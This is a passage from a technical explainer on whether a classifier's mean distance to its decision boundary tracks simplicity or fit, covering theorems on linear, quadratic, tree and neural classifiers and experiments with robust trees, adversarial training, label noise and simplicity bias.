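The strip formula gives the shares exactly. A's cut lies where the density is zero, so its share is 0%. B's cut lies where the density is 0.25, so its share is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 5%. C has two cuts in dense data, one on each side of the pocket, so its share is 10%. The values in the last row are divided by 2/3, the average distance between two points of the same class, as in NCERScore.

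B fits the data much worse than A and cuts through one of the classes, yet its mean distance is higher. Points in the right-hand class are on average only 0.5 from B's boundary, but those in the left-hand class are on average 4 away. Counting misclassified points as distance zero lowers B's mean only to 2.125, still above A's, because those points are close to the boundary anyway.

### Moving a boundary

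B's high score follows from a general rule. For a single cut t, the mean boundary distance is E|X − t|, where X is a random data point. Moving the cut slightly to the right takes it farther from every point on its left and closer to every point on its right, so the mean rises if more than half of the points are on the left. The mean is therefore smallest at the median, where half the data lie on each side. The density at the cut affects only how quickly the slope of the mean distance changes as the cut moves. The same is true of a flat boundary in several features if it moves without turning.

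With two classes of equal size, any single cut that separates them perfectly is a median of the data, so no other single cut has a lower mean boundary distance. In the example, this applies to every cut between −1 and 1, including A's. A's mean is also no higher for being in the middle of the gap. A cut at 0.99 classifies every point correctly and has the same mean, 2.00, although the nearest data are only 0.01 away. That cut has 2.25% of the points within 0.1 of it, compared with none for A.

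Unequal classes can reverse the result, so that a bad fit has more points near the boundary and a lower score. Suppose the left-hand class makes up 80% of the data and the right-hand class 20%. The median is then at −1.75, inside the larger class. A cut there has an accuracy of 70%, with 8% of points within 0.1 of it and a mean distance of about 1.18. The perfect cut at 0 still has a mean distance of 2.00.

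### Adding to a boundary

Classifier C keeps classifier A's boundary at 0 and adds two more. Each point's distance is measured to the nearest boundary, so adding boundaries can shorten that distance but never lengthen it. The mean and median distances therefore can't increase either, under any norm.

The drop in the mean depends on how many points are closer to the new piece than to the old boundary, and how much closer they are. In C, the pocket lowers the average distance in the right-hand class from 2 to 0.415. Most of the overall drop comes from points that are more than 0.1 from any boundary but still much closer to the pocket than to the cut at 0, and only about a quarter comes from points within 0.1 of a boundary.

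The drop in the mean depends little on the number of errors. If the pocket runs only from 2 to 2.02, accuracy rises to 99.5%, but the mean is still about 1.25. The mean can also fall when the pocket contains no data. If the pocket runs from 4 to 4.2, the classifier makes no errors and no point is within 0.1 of a boundary, yet the mean falls from 2.00 to 1.75. So the score can fall without more points lying very close to the boundary.

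A pocket may also be correct. If the points from 2 to 2.2 belong to the left-hand class, C is 100% accurate and A only 95%. C would still have the lower score, because the distances do not depend on the true labels.

Pockets like C's can appear when a classifier fits wrongly labelled training points. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found such labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also prove that even a small rate of random label errors can put a wrong prediction close to every point in the dense regions of the data. This happens for any classifier that fits every training label, provided that there are enough training points and that a limited number of dense regions contain much of the data. The pockets can be as small as a single point.

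In the example, suppose 5% of 1,000 training points are wrongly labelled at random, and the classifier puts a tiny pocket of the wrong class around each mislabelled point. About nine in ten new points then lie within 0.1 of a pocket. The mean boundary distance falls from 2.00 to about 0.04, while accuracy can stay close to 100%.

With many features, small pockets may be far from nearly all data points. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, extend the theorem to any data in a bounded region, but the number of training points it requires grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the data. They estimate that the extended theorem would require at least 10⁷⁸⁴ images for MNIST with L∞ changes of up to 0.2. They also prove that no general theorem can avoid such growth. In their counterexample, the data are spread evenly over the surface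 of a sphere of radius 1, and the true boundary is at x₁ = 0.5. Even when the number of training points grows exponentially with the number of features, some classifier fits every wrong label and leaves almost all points safe from changes smaller than 0.25. In high dimensions, a typical point on this sphere is about 0.5 from the true boundary and about 1.3 from the nearest training point, so tiny pockets would hardly affect the mean distance.

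Yet in experiments on MNIST, wrong labels have a strong effect with only 50,000 training images. Paleka and Sanyal conclude that the explanation must involve the kinds of boundary that particular models tend to form. In a decision tree, for example, a leaf's box is limited only in the features tested on the path to it, and it extends across the full range of the others. If the example had nine more features and a tree made C's pocket by splitting the first feature at 2 and 2.2, the pocket would extend through the data along all the other features. The mean would still be about 1.21. To enclose a small pocket on every side, a tree would need two splits for each feature.

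A new split can also move the existing boundary instead of adding to it. Suppose a leaf covering 0 to 2 predicts A, and the region beyond 2 predicts B. If the tree splits that leaf at 1 and assigns the right half to B, the boundary moves from 2 to 1. Distances can then increase for some points and decrease for others.

### When more points near the boundary mean a lower score

The claim is certain to hold when one classifier's near-boundary share is at least as high as the other's at every ε, and higher over some range of ε. The integral then gives the first classifier a lower mean distance. This happens when C is compared with A, and whenever one boundary contains all of the other and its extra pieces are closer to some data points than the shared part is.

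If the margin curves cross, the share of points within a small ε of the boundary does not determine which classifier has the higher mean distance. B has more points than A within every distance below 2, but fewer within any distance between 2 and 5. Compared with A, B's extra near points lower its mean by 0.50 and its distant points raise it by 0.75, so B has the higher mean. Curves can also cross when both classifiers are perfectly accurate. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* illustrates this with a smooth boundary and a squiggly one that separate the same points.

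A poor fit can therefore raise or lower the score. It lowers the mean if the misplaced boundary moves towards the median of the data, as with the unequal classes, or if the classifier adds unnecessary pieces of boundary among the points, as C does. It raises the mean if the boundary ends up to one side of the data, as B's does. Unnecessary pieces are more typical of a fully grown tree than of a simple one.

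## Theorems on simple and flexible classifiers

Four years before CERTIFAI, Fawzi and colleagues had also traced low robustness to classifiers that are too simple. They proved upper limits on the mean boundary distance for linear and quadratic classifiers, and concluded that small changes flip predictions when a classifier is not flexible enough for its task. (A family of classifiers is flexible if its boundaries can take many shapes.) The theorems give little support to CERTIFAI's explanation of the diabetes tree's low score, because they mainly restrict classifiers that are both simple and accurate, and that tree was the least accurate model in its comparison.

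### The limit for linear classifiers

Suppose two classes are equally common, every data point lies within M of the origin, and the boundary of a linear classifier f(x) = w·x passes through the origin. Under L2,

mean of D ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖ + 2MR

where m₁ and m₂ are the average points of the two classes and R is the risk, the probability that a prediction is wrong.

The proof starts by dividing w by its length, which gives a vector u of length 1, so D(x) = |u·x|. Let y be +1 for points of the first class and −1 for points of the second.

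1. If the classifier is right about x, then u·x has the same sign as y, and D(x) = y(u·x).
2. If it is wrong, the signs differ, and D(x) = −y(u·x), which equals y(u·x) + 2D(x).
3. The mean of D is therefore the mean of y(u·x), plus twice the mean of D with correctly classified points counted as zero.
4. Because the classes are equally common, the mean of y(u·x) is ½u·(m₁ − m₂). This is at most ½‖m₁ − m₂‖, since u has length 1.
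5. No point is farther than M from a boundary through the origin, so the other term is at most 2MR.

A linear classifier that is nearly always right has a low mean distance from data points to its boundary whenever the class averages are close together. The averages can be close even when a flat boundary separates the classes, because images within a class vary so much. Half the distance between the averages is 0.14 for handwritten fours and fives scaled to length 1, and 0.06 for photographs of aeroplanes and cars. A linear classifier that made no mistakes on the digits could have a mean distance of at most 0.14, a fifth of the average distance from a digit to the nearest one of the other class.

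The limit rises with the risk, so it gives no reason to expect a worse fit to score lower. On the digits, M is 1, and a risk of 7% doubles the limit to 0.28. If the boundary need not pass through the origin, the last term becomes 4MR and the limit rises faster. Unequal classes raise the limit by M times the difference between their shares, which is 0.6M for an 80/20 split. With that split, the theorem hardly restricts the score, even for an accurate classifier.

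### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with square images of d pixels. Images in the first class contain one vertical line, and images in the second contain one horizontal line. Pixels on the line start at 1 and the rest at 0. Fawzi and colleagues then add a small amount a to every pixel in the vertical-line images and subtract a from every pixel in the horizontal-line images. People would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but total brightness also distinguishes them.

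A linear classifier can use the brightness:

f(x) = (sum of the pixels)/√d − 1

The line has √d pixels, so the sum is √d + da for a vertical line and √d − da for a horizontal one. The output is √d·a or −√d·a. Because the weight vector has length 1, every image is exactly √d·a from the boundary. The class averages differ by 2a in every pixel, so half the distance between them is also √d·a. This classifier therefore reaches the upper limit on mean distance for linear classifiers without errors. If a is zero, the averages coincide and no linear classifier can separate the classes.

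A quadratic classifier can detect the direction of the line. For images of two pixels by two, Fawzi and colleagues use one that factors into

f(x) = (top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

For a vertical line, both brackets are 1 or both are −1, so the product is 1. For a horizontal line, the brackets have opposite signs, so the product is −1. One bracket has to reach zero for the prediction to flip. The smallest change that does this moves the bracket's two pixels towards each other by ½ each, which is an L2 distance of √(¼ + ¼) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. This distance doesn't depend on the brightness a, because a cancels within each bracket. With a = 0.05, the linear classifier's distance is only 0.1.

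Both classifiers are perfectly accurate, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in their robustness. The quadratic classifier is more robust only when a is below about 0.35, because the linear classifier's distance grows with a and exceeds the quadratic classifier's 0.71 beyond that point.

### The limit for quadratic classifiers

The general quadratic classifier in the theorem is f(x) = xᵀAx, a weighted sum of products of two features, including squares. For equally common classes,

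mean of D ≤ 2√(K(½‖C₁ − C₂‖* + 2M²R))

C₁ and C₂ are tables of second moments, which hold the average product of every pair of features in each class. The starred norm adds up the singular values of their difference, a measure of its overall size. K is at least 1, and is larger when f can curve much more strongly in one direction (up or down) than in the other. (The paper prints M instead of M², which is safe only if M is at most 1.)

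This limit can be higher because two classes can have nearly the same averages but different second moments. In the two-by-two images, each pixel is lit in half the images of either class, so the averages are only 4a apart, or 0.2 when a is 0.05. But pixels in the same column light up together only when the line is vertical, so the difference between the second moments has size 2 + 8a, or 2.4.

The limit may be higher than any classifier can reach. Here it is about 2.19, but the origin is on the boundary of every classifier of this kind, so no image can be farther from the boundary than its own length, and the longest image has a length of 1.49. On the digits, the limit for a quadratic classifier with no errors and K = 1 is 1.4, which is also more than the length of an image. The evidence that a quadratic classifier can do better comes from the direct calculation of 0.71, not from the theorem.

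Both limits follow from a more general result, which applies if D(x) ≤ τ|f(x)|^γ for some fixed τ and γ, so that any point with an output near zero is close to the boundary. For linear classifiers γ is 1, and for quadratic ones it is ½. The result gives no useful limit for a single decision tree that outputs only +1 or −1. Since |f(x)| is always 1, τ must be at least the largest distance of any point, so the limit on the mean distance is no lower than that.

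Trees can still classify the line images, and the distances to a tree's decision boundary are easy to work out by hand. The table compares five classifiers on the four two-by-two images, with a = 0.05.

| Classifier | Errors | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, total brightness | 0 of 4 | 0.10 |
| Linear, top row minus bottom row | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Quadratic, direction of the line | 0 of 4 | 0.71 |
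| Tree, top-left pixel split at 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0 of 4 | 0.05 |
| Tree, top-left and bottom-left pixels split at 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 0.48 |

The second linear classifier predicts "horizontal" only if the top row is clearly brighter than the bottom one, so it misclassifies the line in the bottom row. It still has the highest mean distance in the table. Its mean is 0.375 even if the misclassified image counts as zero, which is well above the mean of the linear classifier that makes no errors.

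Both trees have four leaves and make no mistakes, but one has a mean distance to the decision boundary nearly ten times the other's. The more robust tree predicts "vertical" when its two pixels are both bright or both dark. Ordinary training would not choose that tree's first split, because splitting any pixel at 0.5 leaves one image of each class on each side and so has zero gain. A split at 0 has a positive gain, even though it passes within 0.05 of two images.

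### Tasks where robustness requires a more complex rule

For the line images, a slightly more complex rule was enough. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed two tasks to test whether robustness can require a more complex classifier than accuracy does, and how much more complex.

In the first task, the label is +1 or −1, and each of n features independently matches it with probability 0.51. With 100,000 features, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the correct label, more than six standard deviations from zero, so its sign is almost always right. But moving every feature by just over 0.02 towards the wrong label usually reverses the sign. Nakkiran proves that under L∞ changes of up to 0.5, every linear classifier fails on at least a fixed share of inputs (about 11% by his argument), however many features there are. The plain sum fails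 on nearly all inputs. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 withstands any L∞ change smaller than 1.

Whether rounding helps depends on the norm. For a typical input with 100,000 features, rounding raises the boundary distance from 0.02 to 1 under L∞ and from 6.3 to about 32 under L2. Under L1, the norm on which CERTIFAI's distance is based, rounding lowers the distance from 2,000 to 1,000 because moving 1,000 features just past zero now flips the prediction, so the classifier that rounds would get the lower score even though it is more complex.

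The second task encodes the label in one faint feature and also in a string of binary digits, from which a function g computes it. A classifier that reads only the faint feature is perfectly accurate, but a small change to the input erases that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g. If computing g much more accurately than by guessing takes exponential time, every faster classifier fails on nearly half the inputs under attack. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature.

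In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion for classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. In a simple example, points form a grid on a flat sheet, with each point raised slightly if it belongs to one class and lowered slightly if it belongs to the other. The sheet separates the classes but lies very close to every point. A classifier that withstands changes larger than these small heights cannot rely on them, so it has to learn the class of each grid point separately. With five positions along each of ten directions, there are almost ten million points. Li and colleagues prove that for some assignments of classes, a robust network needs a size exponential in the number of features, d, even if it may fail on a small share of inputs. Robustly fitting N training points takes only about Nd parameters, apart from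 logarithmic factors, so the difficulty lies in new inputs.

The network size needed for robustness at the training points alone depends on how far those points must be from the decision boundary. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, measure this distance as a fraction ρ of half the gap between the closest points of different classes. When ρ is tiny, robust fitting takes no more parameters than ordinary fitting, up to logarithmic factors. For larger ρ, they construct a data set on which the network's first layer needs at least ρ²d units, where d is the number of features, provided there are more points than features. With 784 features, that is 8 units for ρ = 0.1 and 196 for ρ = 0.5.

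### What the theory gives for trees

Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, studied trees under L∞, with features between −1 and 1. If points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some tree of depth at most 6d/r fits every training point and is robust around each one. However, a tree of that depth can have exponentially many leaves. Their example of a task that needs such a large tree is parity, where every feature is −1 or 1 and the class depends on whether the number of 1s is even. With 20 features, a tree needs a size of at least 262,144 to reach 75% accuracy. This is a cost of accuracy, since a smaller tree fails even on unchanged points. (The more robust tree for the line images solves the two-feature version.)

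Another theorem by Moshkovitz and colleagues is more favourable to simple models. If a flat boundary separates the classes with some margin, a short risk score can be both accurate and robust. A risk score adds up points for yes-or-no questions about single features, such as "aged 75 or over". The robustness comes from the training method, which alters the data slightly while keeping the classes separable. Under the same assumption, ordinary tree training also produces a small and accurate tree, but doesn't guarantee that the tree is robust.

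### Model size and noisy labels

Other theorems count parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with P parameters that fits n noisy training points more closely than the noise should allow. They prove that its steepest slope must be at least about

√(nd/P)

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how closely it fits. About n parameters are generally enough to fit the points, but keeping the slope moderate takes about nd. With 784 features and P equal to n, the slope is at least about 28.

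The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a limited slope has nearly the same value at almost all data points. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. If the labels are random, such a function matches all n of them with probability of only about exp(−nd/L²), where L is its steepest slope. A family of F functions therefore contains a match with probability at most F·exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/ln F. For a family with P parameters, ln F is roughly P.

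Later work relaxes the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any data in a bounded region, but its limit of √(n/P) no longer includes the number of features. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes Bubeck and Sellke's requirement that the parameters be of moderate size for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units, though its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the original rate for data with heavier tails and for sequences in which each point depends on the one before.

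A steep slope does not by itself put the boundary close to the data, because rescaling the output leaves the boundary in place. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore prove a version for the mean L2 boundary distance. They take a finite family of F classifiers and set P = ln F, which must be at least n. They also assume that even the best classifier in the family is wrong on at least a share η of new data, for instance because some labels are noisy. With high probability, any classifier whose training error is at least η below that best possible risk then has

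mean of D < the larger of (c₁/η)·√(P/(nd)) and c₂/√d

where c₁ depends on the data distribution and c₂ also depends weakly on η. If P is close to n, the limit shrinks like 1/√d as features are added. Avoiding this takes a P of about nd.

Networks with 32-bit weights form a finite family, with P about 22 times the number of weights. For continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove an upper limit on a different quantity, the output's average size divided by its steepest slope. This ratio, like the bound that CLEVER estimates, can be smaller than the distance to the boundary, so an upper limit on the ratio does not limit the mean distance.

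This result comes closest of all to the case of a fully grown tree that fits noisy labels, but it does not explain the low scores on CERTIFAI's small tables. If each split in a diabetes tree chooses one of eight features and one of 1,000 thresholds, it adds ln 8,000, or about 9, to P. A tree with nearly n splits then has a P of about 9n. This exceeds nd, which is 8n, so the limit no longer shrinks.

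A large enough model may still end up with a boundary close to the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) identifies tasks where small L2 changes to the input can make a trained two-layer network misclassify, even though a robust network would fit the same training data. The cause is gradient training's known tendency to maximise the margin in the network's outputs relative to the size of its weights. Maximising this margin can leave the boundary close to the data in input space.

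## Experiments that change a model's flexibility or training

The theorems allow flexible classifiers to have larger mean boundary distances than simple ones, but do not show that trained classifiers have them. Fawzi and colleagues tested this with support vector machines, whose flexibility depends on the kernel. A polynomial kernel can form more intricate boundaries when its degree is higher, and an RBF kernel can when its width is smaller.

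### More flexible support vector machines

Fawzi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten fours from fives, using 2,000 training images, and aeroplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10 photographs, using 1,000. They scaled every image to length 1 and measured L2 distances from the training images to the decision boundary with a search that gives upper bounds on those distances.

| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: mean distance | Photographs: test error | Photographs: mean distance |
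|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, width 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

On the digits, every classifier with a lower test error had a larger mean distance. The more flexible classifiers also fit the data better, so the linear classifier's small mean distance could come from its poor fit or its lack of flexibility. The four nonlinear classifiers are more informative because they all labelled every training image correctly. The distances are measured from those same images, so mistakes at the measured points don't affect the results. The four test errors differ by at most six images in 1,000, which is unlikely to explain why the mean distance doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

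Flexibility is the obvious alternative, but the measured distance of 0.32 may be too high, because gradient searches with an RBF kernel can miss nearby points where the predicted label changes. The two polynomial classifiers avoid this problem, and the more flexible one has a smaller advantage, with a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.19.

On the photographs, extra flexibility did little to increase the distance. The degree-2 classifier's test error was six percentage points lower than the linear one's, but its distance was no larger (0.03 against 0.04, a gap that may be mostly rounding). The best classifier's distance, 0.06, was only 15% of the average distance from a photograph to the nearest one of the other class, compared with 44% for the best classifier on the digits. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that none of the classifiers had captured what distinguishes an aeroplane from a car.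 They suggested either a more flexible family of classifiers or a better training method, and later experiments give more support to better training.

### Depth and capacity in neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues also compared small image networks with one, two and three hidden layers on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. To keep accuracy level, they stopped training early where necessary, so that every network had an error rate of about 35%. A second layer clearly increased the mean distance, and a third added little. Changing the number of feature maps, the pattern detectors within a layer, made almost no difference in a one-layer network. Two much deeper networks trained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, had the same mean distance, 0.3% of the length of the image.

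This is better evidence for an effect of flexibility than the digit experiment, because accuracy did not change. But the networks were trained with early stopping, so they may have differed in training length as well as depth. The distances also came from DeepFool, which can overestimate them by different amounts for different networks. Results from a network that mislabels a third of its images are also weak evidence about modern networks.

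In later work, extra capacity has had no consistent effect on distance to the decision boundary under ordinary training. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, compared two CIFAR-10 networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. After ordinary training, the two networks had almost the same distances. After adversarial training, the distances were greater for the larger network, but it was also trained with different settings.

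In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues measured L∞ distances as they added trees to an ordinary boosted ensemble. On MNIST, going from 20 trees to 200 raised the mean distance from 0.033 to 0.072. On forest-cover data, the same increase lowered it from 0.066 to 0.055, even though accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0%. The distances are upper bounds because the search that found them used only the model's predictions.

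### Trees trained to resist small changes

In that paper, Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to train more robust trees. Their splitting rule, unlike the ordinary one, depends on how close points are to the threshold. They count every training point within ε of the threshold as ambiguous, because a change of size ε could move it to the other side. They then score the split as if the ambiguous points fell on whichever sides give the worst score.

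In the earlier example, ordinary training could equally well choose a feature that separates the classes widely (0.1 against 0.9) or one that barely does (0.49 against 0.51). With ε at 0.05, every point is ambiguous on the narrow-gap feature, and the worst arrangement of these points mixes the classes completely, so the gain is zero. No point is ambiguous on the wide-gap feature, so it keeps its full gain and is selected.

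Finding the exact worst case for every possible split would take too long, so the algorithm approximates it. For a single tree, it places the ambiguous points so that each side gets, as nearly as possible, the same fraction of both classes. For boosted trees, it tries leaving the ambiguous points where they are, moving them all left, moving them all right, and switching each to the opposite side, then keeps the lowest of the four scores.

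The table shows the results for single trees, with the ordinary tree before the robust one. The distances are exact and are measured from points that the tree labels correctly, with features scaled to the range 0 to 1.

| Data set | Test accuracy | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 94.2% → 94.8% | 0.270 → 0.534 | 0.209 → 0.504 | 0.173 → 0.463 |
| Diabetes | 74.7% → 68.8% | 0.075 → 0.204 | 0.065 → 0.204 | 0.060 → 0.203 |
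| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% → 98.6% | 0.127 → 0.358 | 0.106 → 0.358 | 0.096 → 0.358 |

The diabetes row matters most because its data have the same 768 patients and eight features as the Pima data that prompted CERTIFAI's explanation. Both trees had a depth limit of five. The robust tree fitted worse, mislabelling nine more of the 154 test patients than the ordinary tree, but its score, the mean distance, was 2.7 times as large under L1 and 3.4 times as large under L∞.

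On the ionosphere data, accuracy and distance to the boundary both rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that the new rule may also protect a tree from noise in its training data, since it avoids thresholds with many points close by. The robust tree's distance on this dataset is 0.358 under all three norms, so at essentially every point the smallest change that flips the prediction alters a single feature.

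The method also worked on ensembles. For boosted trees that tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, the exact mean L∞ distance rose from 0.064 to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. For random forests on three data sets, the distance grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.8, with accuracy almost unchanged. On a set of RNA data, however, the boosted trees' accuracy fell from 96.5% to 88.0%, and their distance rose only from 0.034 to 0.054. Chen and colleagues also had to allow deeper, more flexible trees on some data sets to keep accuracy close to that of ordinary training. For the digits, the limit was six levels instead of four.

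### What "simple" means for a tree

Chen and colleagues plotted the boundaries of ordinary and robust trees, all of depth five, on made-up data with two features. The robust trees had simpler boundaries. CERTIFAI's explanation links simple boundaries to low scores, but here robust training both simplifies the boundaries and increases the distances. Both can be true, since a tree's simple boundary may be too rigid to follow the gap between the classes, or it may just have few unnecessary cuts.

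Rigidity has no fixed effect on the score. Suppose points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the diagonal separates the classes. A tree with one vertical split through the middle is right about 75% of the points. A tree with a great many splits can follow the diagonal in tiny steps and is right about nearly all of them. Their mean boundary distances are:

| Tree | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
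|---|---|---|---|
| One vertical split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Very fine staircase | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The rigid tree scores lower under L1, on which CERTIFAI's score is based, but higher under L2 and L∞. Rigidity could therefore explain part of the diabetes tree's low score. However, the rigid tree's L1 score is only a quarter lower in this example, while the diabetes tree scored less than a sixth as much as the neural network.

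Adding a piece of decision boundary through an unnecessary split can never increase a point's distance to the boundary, and may reduce it. A tree of depth five can have up to 31 splits, and ordinary training may use some of them to separate a few odd points from their neighbours. The robust splitting rule discourages such splits because they make the neighbours ambiguous, meaning that a small perturbation could move them to the other side.

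Limiting tree depth is a cruder way to reduce the number of cuts, and it worked much less well. Chen and colleagues varied the depth and number of ordinary boosted trees on MNIST, and at every setting the ensembles were far less robust than robustly trained ones. A shallow tree has fewer cuts, but ordinary training doesn't keep them away from the data.

### The same network after ordinary and adversarial training

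Training method made the largest difference for neural networks too. Paiton and colleagues took networks that other groups had already trained and measured distances to the decision boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. One copy of each architecture had ordinary training, and another had adversarial training with L2 changes of up to 0.5.

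For each image, Paiton and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that produced a wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. The search balanced the size of the change against how strongly the network still favoured the correct class, repeatedly adjusting the weight given to each. Like other searches on large networks, it gives upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary. The table shows how many of the 100 images ResNet-50 mislabelled after changes within each distance, calculated from the accuracies they report.

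| L2 distance | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 97 |

The near-boundary share is lower after adversarial training at every distance in the table. After ordinary training, 46 images lie at most 0.1 from a flip, another 52 at most 0.25 and the last two at most 0.5, so the mean distance found is at most 0.19. For adversarial training, using the lower end of each distance range gives a mean of at least 0.64. Adversarial training therefore raised the mean by a factor of at least 3.4, while the network's accuracy on the full test set was 90.8% instead of 95.3%.

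Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected distances much more than test accuracy or the choice between two architectures did. They measured only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network per training method, but when they checked five copies of each MNIST network, distances varied less between copies than between images.

They found the same pattern for curvature, which measures how sharply the boundary bends. They measured it on 50 of the images, using versions of the networks with smooth activation functions because curvature depends on second derivatives. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both close to the images and midway between images of different classes. Flatness is another kind of simplicity, and it too accompanied larger distances. The architecture was the same in each comparison, so the network with the flatter boundary could also have formed the more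 curved one.

Paiton and colleagues also measured how much of the boundary lies close to each image. After finding the nearest flip, they looked for the next nearest in a perpendicular direction, and continued until they had 50 directions. For 89 of the 100 images, the ordinary ResNet-50's prediction still flipped within a distance of 0.25 in the tenth direction. The boundary also stayed fairly close in random directions between the ones they had found, so small isolated pockets of the wrong class are unlikely to explain these short distances.

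### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Ordinary training often leaves a flexible network's boundary close to the data, even if the network can form one farther away. One proposed reason is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn the simplest feature that predicts the class and ignore the rest. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of white swans and bears. Colour is a simple feature that distinguishes them except for polar bears, while shape almost always works but requires a more complicated boundary.

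To test the idea, they built data sets in which the simplicity of each feature is known. In one data set, the first of 50 features runs from 0.1 to 1 for one class and from −1 to −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. On each of the other 49 features, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Any one of the 50 features predicts the class perfectly.

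Shah and colleagues then shuffled feature values between points to see which features the trained networks used. Shuffling the first feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect. A network with 2,000 hidden units behaved the same way when given 249 banded features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, the networks learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so they had enough capacity to use them.

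Relying on few features keeps boundary distances short. A classifier that thresholds only the first feature at zero has a mean L2 boundary distance of 0.55, however many other features there are. A classifier that gave all d features equal weight would change its prediction only if a sizeable share of them changed, so its distance would grow roughly in proportion to √d.

Another of their data sets is close to the situation in CERTIFAI's explanation. They scattered 10% of the points between −0.1 and 0.1 on the simple feature, regardless of class, so it predicted the class only 95% of the time. The other features, now with seven bands each, still predicted the class perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and had a test accuracy of about 95%. Here a simple boundary does fit worse and have more points close to it, but for a cut at zero, those extra points lower the mean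 distance only from 0.55 to 0.50. Ignoring the 49 other useful features reduces the distance more, and this is caused by the training, since the networks were flexible enough to use them.

Image networks showed the same bias when Shah and colleagues placed a digit above a photograph, always pairing 0 with an automobile and 1 with a truck. Four standard architectures classified the images by the digit alone. The researchers also looked for a single change that would flip one network's predictions for many images at once, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

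It is unclear how far this explains short distances on ordinary data. Shah and colleagues conjecture that it extends beyond their own data sets, and support this with a proof for a small network on a simplified version of the banded data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training increased distances somewhat, but the networks still ignored the complex features, so the distances stayed shorter than they could have been.

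### Wrong labels in the training data

A classifier that fits wrongly labelled training points can end up with extra boundary around them. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether human labelling mistakes have this effect. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 until it fitted every training label, using three versions of the labels: the original set, the majority choice of three human annotators, which was wrong about 9% of the time, and a set with the same share of errors placed at random.

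Under L∞ attacks, the random errors did more harm than the human ones. The network trained on the human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels. Random errors also did more harm on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, where the annotators' majority label was wrong about 40% of the time. The experiment measured error rates under attack, which are related to the near-boundary share, and did not measure mean distances.

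Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few other images near them. To check this, they used a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a model does on an image when that image is missing from its training data. The score is high for unusual images, and mislabelled images had higher scores than average.

They also give an example with one feature, in which half the data lie in a few dense intervals and half in many sparse ones. With 10 dense intervals and 1,000 sparse ones, each dense interval holds 5% of the data and each sparse one 0.05%. If the gaps between intervals are wider than the allowed changes, a wrong label can make only the points in its own interval vulnerable. An error in a dense interval can therefore affect 100 times as many points as one in a sparse interval.

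Label errors in dense regions can have a large effect on robustness. Paleka and Sanyal make a rough comparison using earlier CIFAR-10 experiments by Sanyal and others. When 10% of the training labels were changed at random, an attack needed perturbations of size 0.004 to raise the error rate to 80%, but when 70% were changed, it needed only 0.001. Part of that difference must come from images that the second network misclassified without any attack.

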